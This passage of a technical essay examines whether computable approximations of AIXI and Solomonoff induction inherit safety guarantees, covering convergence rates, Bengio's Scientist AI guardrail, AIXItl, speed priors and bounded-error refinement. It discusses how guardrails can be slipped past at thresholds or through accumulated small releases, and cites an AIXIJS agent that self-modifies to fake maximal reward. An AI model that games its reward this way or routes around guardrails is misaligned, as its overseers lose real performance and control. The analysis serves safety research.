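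The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. A source that prints a billion zeros and then only ones has a short program, because "a billion" takes few bits to write. Just before the change, after a billion nearly perfect predictions, M will almost certainly assign a high probability to another zero. A long record of accuracy therefore does not show that the large errors are over.

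Two probabilities can also differ by a small amount and still have a large ratio, which matters for rare events. Hutter and Muchnik describe a source in which the probability of a 1 at step n is $\tfrac12 n^{-3}$, or one in two billion at step 1,000. If only zeros have appeared, M's probability for a 1 also tends to zero, but the ratio of M's probability to the true one grows at least in proportion to n. If a 1 stands for an accident, the error in this example is on the cautious side, because M overestimates the risk.

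Convergence "with probability 1" also allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik prove that some universal priors fail to converge on a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness for μ. They construct another predictor that converges on all such sequences, but it is not universal.

### Why a limit alone guarantees no safety property

The argument against relying on either kind of convergence has four premises.

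1. Convergence with computation belongs to a family of programs, one for each budget, and changing finitely many members does not change the limit.
2. Any program can therefore be the first member of a convergent family, or its first million members.
3. Convergence with experience depends only on behaviour from some cycle onwards, so it is compatible with any finite history before that.
4. A program violates a safety property at some finite point in a history.

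Neither kind of convergence therefore implies any safety property that a program could violate. A family of programs that opens the door at cycle 5 for every budget below a million steps still converges to the ideal if its programs for larger budgets do. But a user with a budget of 900,000 steps gets a program that opens the door. For convergence with experience, the controller that opens the door only at cycle 5 is a counterexample.

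In practice, developers build a family by giving one algorithm an adjustable budget, where a larger budget means a longer search. Using a single algorithm doesn't exclude bad early members, because the algorithm could be "run the bad program if the budget is below a million, otherwise run the good one". Requiring the algorithm to be a natural truncation of Solomonoff's formula doesn't exclude them either, because by Sterkenburg's result about choosing the universal machine, any computable predictor is such a truncation. To exclude them, the developer has to show how close the algorithm is to the ideal at the budget in use.

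The argument does not show that approximations are dangerous, only that convergence by itself is no evidence that they are safe.

### Rates of convergence

A *computable rate of convergence* would supply the missing information. It is a program that takes a history and a tolerance ε and returns a budget at and above which the answer is within ε of the ideal. For example, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … converges to π with an error smaller than the first term left out, so 2,000 terms are enough for an error below 0.001.

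A function that is limit computable but not computable has no computable rate of convergence. If it had one, an engineer could calculate how long to run the approximating program, run it that long and stop, which would make the function computable. For the halting problem, a computable rate would let a program determine when a provisional "no" had become final, which no program can do in general.

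Without a convergence rate, users cannot tell whether extra computation has helped. As Sterkenburg points out, limit computability does not guarantee that the next estimate is closer to the correct value. On the toy machine, if D's output arrives first, then C's and then A's, the estimated probability of a 1 after 0101 moves from 0 to 1/3 before it reaches the correct 1/7, so the second estimate is further off than the first.

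Sterkenburg also asks how anyone would use a predictor that is only limit computable. At each step, the user has to stop calculating and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the method is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument produces a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. If no program can make that decision, no machine can carry out the method.

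### What transfers at a single history

Suppose that at a single history, the ideal's best action is worth more than every other action by a gap g above zero. If the program's value estimates converge to the true values with more computation, their errors eventually all stay below g/2. The best action then has the highest estimate, so every later approximation chooses it. In the earlier example, AIXI valued going left at 0.25 and going right at about 0.16, so errors below 0.04 would be small enough. If the ideal's action at such a history is safe, every late enough approximation acts safely there.

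However, no program can find a late enough point for every such history. If one could, running the approximation up to that point would compute AIXI's action wherever there was no tie.

For any finite set of histories with positive gaps, the largest budget that any one of them requires is enough for all of them. An infinite set may have no such budget, because the gaps can shrink toward zero. Suppose that at cycle n, keeping the door shut is worth 1/2 and opening it is worth 1/2 − 1/n. A program with budget s overestimates the value of opening by 1/s and keeps the door shut in a tie. It therefore opens the door whenever 1/s is larger than 1/n, which is at every cycle after the s-th. With a budget of 1,000, it makes its first mistake at cycle 1,001, and a budget of a million only postpones the first mistake to cycle 1,000,001. The value lost at cycle 1,001 is about 0.001, so a tester who measured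 only reward would probably miss the mistake.

This program converges at a computable rate, since its error after s steps is always 1/s, but its step budget does not grow with the history. A controller that used 2n steps at cycle n would overestimate by 1/(2n), which is half the gap, and would never open the door. So a computable rate for the values and a computable lower bound on the gaps are together enough to compute the ideal agent's exact actions. Since no program computes AIXI's actions, AIXI cannot have both.

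### Neth's dilemma

Sterkenburg reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth that involves both kinds of convergence. Solomonoff induction faces two well-known objections: its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, and no program can calculate them exactly. Its defenders reply to the first that predictions from different machines converge with experience, and to the second that programs can approximate the predictions. Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both replies.

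The first reply works for the full priors. If k extra bits are enough to make machine U run any program written for machine V, then, for all data x,

$$M_U(x)\ge 2^{-k}M_V(x)$$

The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. By this inequality, the total log loss of U's predictor never exceeds that of V's by more than k bits, however long the data. If k is 1,000, U's predictor could guess at 50:50 for 1,000 symbols that V's predicts perfectly, but not indefinitely. A classical theorem about Bayesian forecasters then implies that the two predictors' forecasts almost surely converge. "Almost surely" is needed because, as Sterkenburg notes, every pair of these predictors has some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

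Computable approximations lack this guarantee. For each one, the diagonal argument builds a computable sequence to which it gives probability zero, and this sequence can differ between approximations.

Suppose two companies approximate Solomonoff induction with short lists of hypotheses. The first company's machine has a short program for the pattern 010101…, so its list contains that pattern and a fair coin, with weight 1/2 each. On the second company's machine, the program for the pattern is too long to include, so its list contains only the fair coin. The data then alternate forever. After ten symbols, the first company's weight on the pattern is 1024/1025, while the second company will always give each symbol probability 1/2. The first company's probability that the pattern will continue forever tends to 1, while the second company's stays at 0. The total variation distance between them,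 which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event, therefore tends to its maximum of 1. The full priors would have converged on these data, since both give the pattern some weight.

Defenders of approximation could reply that the second company would learn this pattern if it added hypotheses as the data grew. But the procedure for adding hypotheses is itself a computable predictor, so the diagonal argument still produces a sequence that it never learns. Defenders could instead accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences. Those approximations would converge with one another, but they would all exclude some computable patterns in advance, and a universal prior was appealing because it excluded none.

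A third reply is that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one, and its calculations only represent that prior. It is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine, which acts on the numbers it calculates.

The remaining option is to accept that every usable prior contains assumptions and to state them, which is close to Sterkenburg's advice. Some guarantees still hold. He shows that on every sequence, a Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor on its list by at most log₂(1/weight) bits, where the weight is the one the mixture assigns to that predictor. For 1,000 predictors with equal weights, that is just under 10 bits. This bound holds at every finite time, but it doesn't ensure good predictions if every predictor on the list is poor.

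The dilemma also applies to safety claims. Two companies could each build an approximation of Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, and the two systems could forever give different estimates of how dangerous the same action is, so that a mentor takes over in one and not in the other. Both companies could truthfully say that their method converges to a universal ideal as its computing budget grows.

### The case for a safe Bayesian limit

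Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have made the most developed case for relying on convergence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose Scientist AI, a system designed to answer questions with probabilities and to have no goals of its own. One part generates theories that explain the data. A neural network then learns to answer questions by averaging over the theories, weighting each by its probability given the data (its Bayesian posterior). Bengio and colleagues state that "increasing computational power reliably improves accuracy" and that the answers converge to the correct probabilities.

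Their reason is that the training objective reaches its minimum only at the Bayesian answer. The theories can also generate as much synthetic training data as computing power allows, so computing power is the only limit on how closely the network matches that answer. In ordinary language models, by contrast, they see deception increase with computing power. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the objective is minimised by the predictor that "fits the data and has a small description length", which makes it similar to Solomonoff's predictor.

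Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the premises in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper from Bengio's organisation, LawZero. They hold the dataset fixed, so their limit concerns computation, not experience. They also add a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. They conclude that the deployed system is safe in the limit if the predictor converges to the posterior and the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior.

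The objective has a unique minimum, but training may not reach it, so Bengio and colleagues assume convergence separately. They assume that the share of deployment questions with an error above a threshold $\delta_t$ tends to zero as training continues, and that $\delta_t$ also tends to zero. They give no rate of convergence and leave measuring the error from limited computing power to future work.

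Even a low error rate can produce many errors. If the predictor misjudges one question in a million and the system answers ten million, it will misjudge about ten. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. The problem is worse if another AI system searches for plans that the guardrail will accept, since the search may disproportionately turn up questions on which the predictor is overconfident. They place adversarial questions outside the paper's scope.

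Bengio and colleagues infer that as the predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded predictor approaches the guarded posterior. This needs a further condition, because it can fail when the exact value lies at the guardrail's threshold. Suppose the guardrail withholds answers that raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 or more, and the posterior's exact figure for one answer is 0.1. If the predictor's estimate after t training steps is 0.1 − 1/t, the error approaches zero, but the guardrail releases the answer at every step. A margin would fix this. If the error is below 0.01, withholding every answer estimated at 0.09 or more blocks this one. The paper recommends conservative margins, but choosing a large enough margin requires a bound on the error, which convergence alone does not provide.

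The guardrail must also be adequate when it uses the exact posterior. Many releases can each stay below the threshold while their effects add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects add, the total rise is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume adequacy over the whole deployment. They also measure safety by the posterior's own probabilities, which can be wrong if the data do not reveal a hazard. For the posterior to approach the truth as data accumulate, they require informative data and at least one correct model among the hypotheses.

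Their design avoids the problem of shrinking gaps by limiting the length of questions. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many questions of bounded length, so if the predictor converges on each one, it is accurate on all of them after some point in training. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ questions of 1,000 tokens, and the argument does not establish when that point comes.

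Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for every training step, so their main safety claim does not rest on the limit. They call a predictor dangerous if its guarded deployment would raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen level. They then group predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training increases that share. The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in 1,000.

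This theorem avoids the limit-only argument because it applies to the predictor in use. Its strength depends on C and R, which the paper says nobody can directly compute in practice. To suggest that R is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must make 10,000 errors, 100 for each of 100 users, before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But if a single flaw, such as failing to recognise one form of manipulation, causes all 10,000 errors and 1% of predictors have it, the share is 1%. LawZero itself describes the paper as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

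The training objective offers a better but incomplete reply to the limit-only argument. Its minimum is known to be zero, so developers could use the remaining loss to measure how far the predictor still is from the posterior. Solomonoff's prior provides no such measure. But developers can estimate the loss only from the theories and questions they have sampled. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares searching for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and says that without visiting every spot there is no guarantee of finding them all. If training has tried a random tenth of the possible theories, there is a 90% chance that it has missed the best one. The network could match the relative probabilities of all the theories it has tried, with a measured loss near zero, and still be far from the posterior.

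## Approximation under limits on time and program length

Convergence alone guarantees little about a running program, because nobody can compute how far the program is from an ideal such as AIXI. One remedy is to replace the single uncomputable ideal with a computable one for each combination of limits on time and program length. An engineer then compares the code only with the ideal for the limits it runs under.

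### A separate target for each budget

The simplest such ideal keeps AIXI's planning rule but drops hypotheses that are too long or too slow. With a limit of l bits on program length and t steps on running time, the universal mixture becomes

$$\xi^{t,l}(x\mid a)=\sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\rho(x\mid a)$$

Here ρ is an environment program with length ℓ(ρ) and running time t(ρ). It gives probability ρ(x | a) to the percepts x if the agent takes the actions a. The sum has at most about $2^l$ terms and each takes at most t steps, so a program can compute the sum exactly. For any finite planning horizon, a program can therefore refine the agent that plans with this mixture.

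Exactly refining the truncated agent means less than exactly refining AIXI would. Every program refines a specification that lists its own behaviour, so a specification for fixed limits on time and program length is only as useful as the theorems about it. Theorems about AIXI don't establish its usefulness, because the truncated agent is a different agent. The truncated agent still learns any environment on its list, for instance, but this isn't guaranteed if the true environment takes t + 1 steps to compute.

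A theorem can also hold for a target that isn't worth reaching. Planning with the truncated mixture takes about $2^l$ times as long as brute-force planning in a known environment. Brute-force search plays chess badly at any reasonable time limit, and the agent would need $2^l$ times as much computing time to play as well.

### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl avoids this problem by searching over policies instead of environments. A policy program can use any method, including a clever chess algorithm. In each cycle it outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward it will earn under the full universal mixture. The estimate is valid if it does not exceed the true value. AIXItl limits each policy to l bits and t steps per cycle, and each proof of validity to $l_P$ bits.

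1. List every string of $l_P$ bits, and keep those that prove, in a fixed formal system, that some policy's claims are valid at every history.
2. Discard the policies longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining policy on the history so far. If a policy has not finished after t steps, stop it and count its claim as 0.
4. Take the action of the policy with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and go back to step 3.

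Without the proofs, a program that always claimed a million points would win every time. The true values are uncomputable, but some valid claims are easy to prove. For example, if rewards are never negative, a policy can run hypotheses for a fixed number of steps and claim only the expected reward it has found by then.

The search in step 1 takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, and each later cycle takes on the order of $t\,2^l$. With l = 100 and t = one million, one cycle takes about $10^{36}$ steps, which would take a computer running $10^{18}$ steps a second about 40 billion years. A proof about a policy also has to describe the policy, so $l_P$ is usually much larger than l. With $l_P$ = 1,000, step 1 takes about $10^{307}$ steps. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes algorithms of this kind as impractical in general.

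AIXItl's optimality theorem compares the claims of policies, not the rewards they would earn. At every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any policy that is at most l bits long, runs within t steps per cycle and has a validity proof of at most $l_P$ bits. If one policy would earn 0.9 but has a provable claim of only 0.3, and another would earn 0.5 and has a provable claim of 0.5, AIXItl follows the second.

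AIXItl can also earn less than it claims, because it may change policies between cycles. Suppose a policy unlocks a store in one cycle and collects 10 points in the next. It claims 10 in the first cycle, and AIXItl unlocks the store. In the second cycle the policy claims only 0, which is valid because a claim may be too low but not too high, and AIXItl switches to another policy that claims 1. A version of the first policy that claimed 10 in both cycles would prevent this, but only if that version and its proof fit within the limits.

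As all three limits grow, the highest claim at any given history rises towards the optimal value, so AIXItl approaches AIXI at each history separately. In the earlier example, going left was worth 0.25 and going right about 0.16. Once the highest claim exceeds 0.16, it must come from a policy that goes left, since no valid claim for going right can be that high. But AIXItl has only lower bounds on values, so the objections to relying on a limit apply to it too. Separately, it also fails when it is part of the world it acts on.

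The default claim of 0 also requires that rewards are never negative. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has hypotheses with a reward of −L, so a designer would first have to add L to every reward. That would change the agent's preferences about hypotheses that end early, because ending would count as a reward of −L in every remaining cycle.

### Priors that penalise slow programs

A *speed prior* gives slow programs less weight instead of discarding them. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one, $S_{Fast}$, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a second, $S_{Kt}$, and proved the first general bounds on the errors and running times of both. If program p has length |p| and takes t(p, x) steps to print x, then

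$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}\qquad\qquad S_{Fast}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where ≈ means equal up to a constant factor.

The penalty can reverse a prediction. On the toy machine from the first section, programs A and C both fit the data 0101, but A prints 0 next and C prints 1. Solomonoff's prior makes 0 four times as likely as 1. Suppose A takes 100 steps to print five symbols and C takes 5. Then $S_{Kt}$ gives 01010 a weight of 1/4 ÷ 100 = 1/400 and 01011 a weight of 1/16 ÷ 5 = 1/80, which makes 1 five times as likely as 0.

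| | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{Fast}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sources with a useful loss bound | Any source that a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time | Deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time |
| Errors in n predictions of such a deterministic sequence | Order log n | Order log n |
| Time to approximate the prior of any n symbols | At most doubly exponential in n, but not polynomial | At most exponential in n, but not polynomial |
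| Time when the data come from a polynomial-time sequence | At most exponential | Polynomial |

The bound grows logarithmically, so going from a thousand predictions to a million only about doubles it. For random sources, the loss of $S_{Kt}$ exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the source by at most order $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Filan and colleagues suspect that $S_{Fast}$ has no comparable guarantee for such sources.

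The running times differ because the two priors treat long programs differently. The algorithm for both works in phases, and phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. After k phases, the part of $S_{Fast}$ still missing is at most $2^{-k}$, but for $S_{Kt}$ the bound is 2/(k + 1). After ten phases, these bounds are about 0.001 and 0.18. The missing part has to be small compared with the prior probability of the data, which can be tiny. For 20 symbols, ignoring smaller terms, this takes about 40 phases and $10^{14}$ steps for $S_{Fast}$, but about a million phases and $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps for $S_{Kt}$.

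No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior closely on all data. If one could, the diagonal argument would give a sequence that that program always got wrong. But a polynomial-time program could print that sequence, so the prior has to learn it. Filan and colleagues note that each of these priors, like Solomonoff's, predicts every sequence in some class and therefore lies outside that class. Vladimir Vovk's 1989 predictor runs in polynomial time, but its designer must set a limit on the source's complexity and running time beforehand, and it can fail on sources beyond that limit.

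More computing power brings a program that approximates a speed prior closer to that prior, which is a different ideal from Solomonoff's. If the data come from a program that needs $2^n$ steps to print n symbols, predicting with Solomonoff's prior leads to a limited total number of errors. The error bound for $S_{Kt}$ exceeds the number of predictions, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues also show that the strings no program can print within t steps have a combined prior probability of at most 1/t. A future that takes more than a billion steps to compute therefore has a probability below one in a billion, so a safety theorem that relies on these probabilities may cover only events that can be decided quickly.

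### UCAI

Katayama (2019) removes the limits on both time and program length in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. The resulting agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), considers environment programs of every length, but only those written in a language whose programs always finish. Some typed functional programming languages have this property.

An agent can sometimes make an exact choice without running all its infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has one action left. It has run programs with a total weight of 0.9, which contribute 0.5 to the value of going left and 0.3 to the value of going right. The remaining programs have a total weight of 0.1, so they can raise the value of going right to at most 0.4, and going left is still better. AIXI's hypotheses do not allow this in general, because some of them may stall.

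Exact ties would still be a problem, as they are for AIXI. Katayama therefore reduces each program's weight by a tiny random amount, so that accidental ties have probability zero. He proves that the choice of action is then computable with probability 1.

A program can refine UCAI exactly, but with no useful bound on how long each action takes. If the agent has a deadline, Katayama suggests choosing at random among the actions still tied at the precision reached so far. An agent that does this no longer refines UCAI exactly, and one of the tied actions may be unsafe.

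With more time, the deadline version approaches UCAI, which differs from AIXI because a language whose programs always finish leaves out some computable environments that always respond. In cycle n, one such environment runs the language's nth program on the actions so far and returns a different percept from that program's. Katayama considers the restriction harmless, because the real world does not have to complete an arbitrarily long computation within one cycle.

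The claim in Katayama's title needs a qualification. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of environment programs, but that describes the truncated mixture. AIXItl limits policies and proofs, and it evaluates policies using the full universal mixture. UCAI has a richer set of hypotheses than the truncated mixture, but this does not show that it outperforms AIXItl.

### MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors

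Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW to run on an ordinary workstation. It plans by sampling possible futures, and its hypotheses are *context trees*, which predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history.

A context tree specifies how many recent bits to use for a prediction. One tree might use none, while another might use the last bit if it was 0 and the last two if it was 1. There are 5 such trees with a depth of at most 2 and 458,330 with a depth of at most 5. The experiments used depths of up to 96. The program averages over all of the trees exactly, with more weight on smaller ones. At each node, it gives half the weight to a prediction made without older bits and half to the predictions of the branches below. Each new bit changes only one path through the tree, so at depth 96 the program updates 97 nodes per bit.

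Exact planning would take far more computation. In noughts and crosses, with 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, looking nine cycles ahead means considering about $10^{47}$ futures, even ignoring rewards. After 500,000 cycles of experience, MC-AIXI-CTW played nearly optimally against a random opponent by sampling 2,500 futures per move, which took about four seconds. It also came close to the best possible score in seven other small test problems, including a simplified poker that took five million cycles. In a version of Pacman where the player sees only its immediate surroundings, it learnt to find food and run from ghosts but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It matched or beat two rival learning programs on every problem where Veness and colleagues compared them.

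Sampling can miss rare disasters. Suppose an action usually gains 1 point but loses 100,000 points once in 10,000 times, for an average of about −9. If the planner tries the action in 500 sampled futures, there is a 95% chance that none of them includes the loss, and the action then looks like a safe way to gain a point.

Veness and colleagues prove that MC-AIXI-CTW's predictions converge if the environment's rules never change and depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles. To argue that its average reward approaches the optimum, they also assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, which rules out the irreversible mistakes that matter most for safety. They say this argument is not completely rigorous. The program also explores by acting at random, because its planner looks only a few cycles ahead. At the start of learning, 90% to 99.99% of its actions were random, depending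 on the problem.

With more samples, the planner approaches the best plan for its context trees and planning horizon, which may differ from AIXI's plan. Suppose the environment flips a fair coin in every cycle and shows the result. At cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it also reports whether the total number of heads so far is even. A short program describes this environment, so AIXI would soon predict the reports. A context tree of fixed depth can't, because the previous report eventually lies too far back. Veness and colleagues note that a variant of the method has no depth limit. That variant would not help here either, because the tree relies on repeated contexts to make predictions, and a long sequence of coin flips almost never repeats.

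A successor program, Φ-AIXI-CTW, could handle this case. Its trees can use logical statements about the history instead of just recent bits (*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, 2022). A designer could include the statement "the number of heads so far is even". Without the right statement, more computing power would not solve the coin problem. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) calls Φ-AIXI-CTW the best approximation of AIXI at that time, and extends it to take in new statements while it runs.

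Self-AIXI changes the planning rule instead. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it predicts its own future actions with a mixture of policies and chooses the best next action given those predictions, without a full expectimax search. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for pressing a button twice in a row and 1 point for each cycle without a press. If it expects not to press a second time, it sees no benefit in pressing once, so it never presses, and its experience confirms its prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any fixed number of planning steps, there are environments and universal machines for which such an agent never converges to the optimal long-term planner. Extra computing power would not fix this failure, because the theorem concerns ideal agents with universal priors.

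### The one-way-function barrier

AIXItl's running time includes the factor $2^l$ because it tries every program, and results from cryptography limit how far a cleverer algorithm could reduce this factor. A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, any polynomial-time algorithm, even one that uses randomness, has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since finding the primes from their product seems to be hard. Modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

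Prediction is similar to inverting a function. Suppose a program M turns random coin flips into data, and an observer sees only the data. If the observer could sample, with the right probabilities, coin flips that would have produced the data, it could predict what comes next by running M for longer on those flips. If M uses the flips to write a random program and runs it for a limited time, this amounts to Solomonoff induction with a time limit.

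Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin called this task *universal extrapolation*. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines it precisely. It is possible if, for every polynomial-time program M and every polynomial p, there is a polynomial-time randomised program N with the following property. For infinitely many lengths n, and for every input x of length n, these two distributions have a total variation distance of at most 1/p(n):

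- the true coin flips r together with the output M(x; r)
- the coin flips that N proposes after seeing x and M(x; r), together with the same output M(x; r)

N may use different built-in information for each length. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

This guarantee holds only for average cases and only at some lengths. If 1/p(n) is one in a million, N may give completely wrong answers on any set of outputs that M produces less than one time in a million. So even if one-way functions do not exist, the theorem would not ensure good predictions in rare emergencies.

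Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connect the same question to the length of programs. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. According to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), their theorem applies when t is a polynomial with t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. For such t, the existence of one-way functions is equivalent to $K^t$ being *mildly hard on average* to compute. This means that, for one fixed polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong with probability at least 1/p(n) on uniformly random n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n. An algorithm could still be right 99.9% of the time at some length.

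*The program is still there* (2026) proves that finding even a fairly short program can also be hard. If one-way functions exist, some efficiently generated strings of $\ell^2$ bits each have a fast program only slightly longer than $\ell$ bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a fast program even half as long as the string. If P = NP, one-way functions do not exist and the search becomes easy, because an algorithm can build the shortest fast program one bit at a time, checking at each step whether the bits so far can be completed.

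A mixture of programs that each run quickly can predict far better than any efficient program. Suppose a generator expands a secret 1,000-bit key into a million bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. A mixture that includes every fast program gives the generator and its key a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$, so its total log loss is little more than 1,000 bits. An efficient predictor can do hardly better than guessing at 50:50, which has a log loss of a million bits.

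According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved that, under assumptions that include the absence of one-way functions, an efficient learner can learn any sequence that a time-limited process generates. *Learning with Simulators* needs only approximate samples from a time-bounded universal prior, so it avoids calculating the prior's probabilities. A program can easily sample from the prior by using coin flips to write another program and running it for a limited time. Sampling only programs that agree with a long history is hard, because almost all randomly chosen programs do not.

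The barrier applies to methods that must work on all efficiently generated data. It does not prevent a program from predicting language, weather or a factory well, if their patterns are easier to find than a secret key. But a developer who claims to approximate a time-bounded universal predictor efficiently has to say which data the claim covers.

### The best program for a given machine

Another response is to stop comparing programs with an ideal they cannot match. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *bounded optimality* asks which program performs best on a particular machine:

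$$p^*\in\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_M}V(p,M,E)$$

Here M is the machine, $\mathcal{P}_M$ is the set of programs that fit on it, E is the class of environments, and V is the expected utility of running p on M in those environments. Calculation time affects V because the world keeps changing while the program runs. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each correct decision it makes in time. A careful planner is always correct but finishes in time for only 20% of decisions, while a rule of thumb always finishes in time and is correct for 70% of them. The rule of thumb averages 0.7 points per decision and the planner 0.2.

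A machine with finite memory has only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is optimal, and the agent itself is computable. Finding an optimal program can still be very hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which requires a program to match the best one on all sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. A constant factor can be large; AIXItl's factor of $2^l$ is also constant, in that it does not depend on the length of the history.

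*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares systems at many amounts of computing work instead of one. It defines a system's *grasp* as the performance the system can reach at each amount, given a fixed amount of outside information. A system with poor grasp can still succeed by doing much more work, which the paper calls *grind*. AIXItl's search through every policy is an extreme case of grind.

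None of the theorems about AIXI carry over to a bounded-optimal program, because its definition does not mention AIXI. The program is at least as good on average as any other program on the machine, but a high average does not rule out a rare catastrophe. If opening the outer door once in a million cycles slightly raises expected utility, the best program opens it. A designer who wants the door to stay shut has to exclude from $\mathcal{P}_M$ the programs that open it, or penalize opening it heavily enough.

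### Why a larger budget need not be safer

An agent can become less safe as its budget grows, even if it is safe in the limit. Suppose a robot uses the truncated mixture to decide whether to open an outer door. Keeping the door shut earns 0.5 under every hypothesis. Three hypotheses fit the history. Opening the door earns 0 under the 2-bit hypothesis, 10 under the 4-bit one, and −100 under the 6-bit one.

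| Longest program allowed | Value of keeping the door shut | Value of opening it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.13 | 0 | Shut |
| 4 bits | 0.16 | 0.63 | Open |
| 6 bits | 0.16 | −0.94 | Shut |

The robot with a 4-bit limit ignores less of the weight than the robot with a 2-bit limit, so it is closer to the full mixture, but it is the only one of the three that opens the door. A company that tested the 2-bit version and then doubled the limit would make a safe robot unsafe.

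A longer planning horizon can have the same effect. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes an AIXI-like agent that searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile lets the agent modify itself so that everything it perceives appears to give the maximum reward. The agent planned six cycles ahead. It searched normally until the self-modification tile came within its planning horizon, then went straight to that tile and did nothing useful afterwards. From the same position, an agent that planned only three cycles ahead could not have included the tile in its plans.

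## Bounded error in prediction

A program can converge to an ideal agent, or exactly refine a truncated version of it, and still be far from the ideal when someone runs it. A bound on the program's present error would limit that distance. A program is a *bounded-error refinement* of a specification if its behaviour lies within distance ε of a behaviour that the specification permits. Exact refinement is the case ε = 0.

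This definition has no content until it specifies how to measure distance, because dividing every distance by a million would bring every program a million times closer to the ideal without changing its behavior. It must also specify the situations in which distance is measured, because a predictor can agree with the ideal on ordinary days but disagree with it during fires.

### Choosing a distance

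The choice of distance can determine whether a series of programs approaches an ideal. In *Formal Program Development with Approximations*, Boiten and Derrick (2005) first define the distance between two systems as $2^{-n}$, where n is the length of the shortest test that distinguishes them. To distinguish a queue with room for 256 items from an unlimited one, a tester has to overfill it and then empty it, so the distance is only $2^{-515}$. Larger queues are even closer to the unlimited one. But an adder that works only for totals below some limit stays at distance 1/8 from an ideal adder, however high the limit, because one addition of a large enough number exposes the difference. For such cases, Boiten and Derrick propose a distance that counts the inputs a system handles correctly.

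Boiten and Derrick also define a distance that weights each test by how likely it is to occur. If a robot controller fails only in a situation that arises once in a million runs, this distance is one in a million, however severe the failure is. They note that a worst-case distance is useful for safety analysis. A developer eventually replaces the ideal with one approximation, such as the queue of 256. Boiten and Derrick call this step a "compromise" and say that it generally does not preserve correctness.

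### Approximate simulation and retrenchment

Control engineers use a form of bounded-error refinement that does preserve some safety properties. It applies to systems whose outputs have a natural distance between them, such as positions in metres. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) defines an *approximate simulation relation*, which pairs states of one system with states of another. Paired states have outputs within ε of each other, and whenever the first system moves, the second has a move that leads to another pair. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) uses a version that works in both directions. Suppose an ideal robot always stays at least 1 metre from a ledge, and a real robot is related to it in this way with ε = 0.1 metres. The real robot then always stays at least 0.9 metres from the ledge, because the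 bound holds at every moment of every run.

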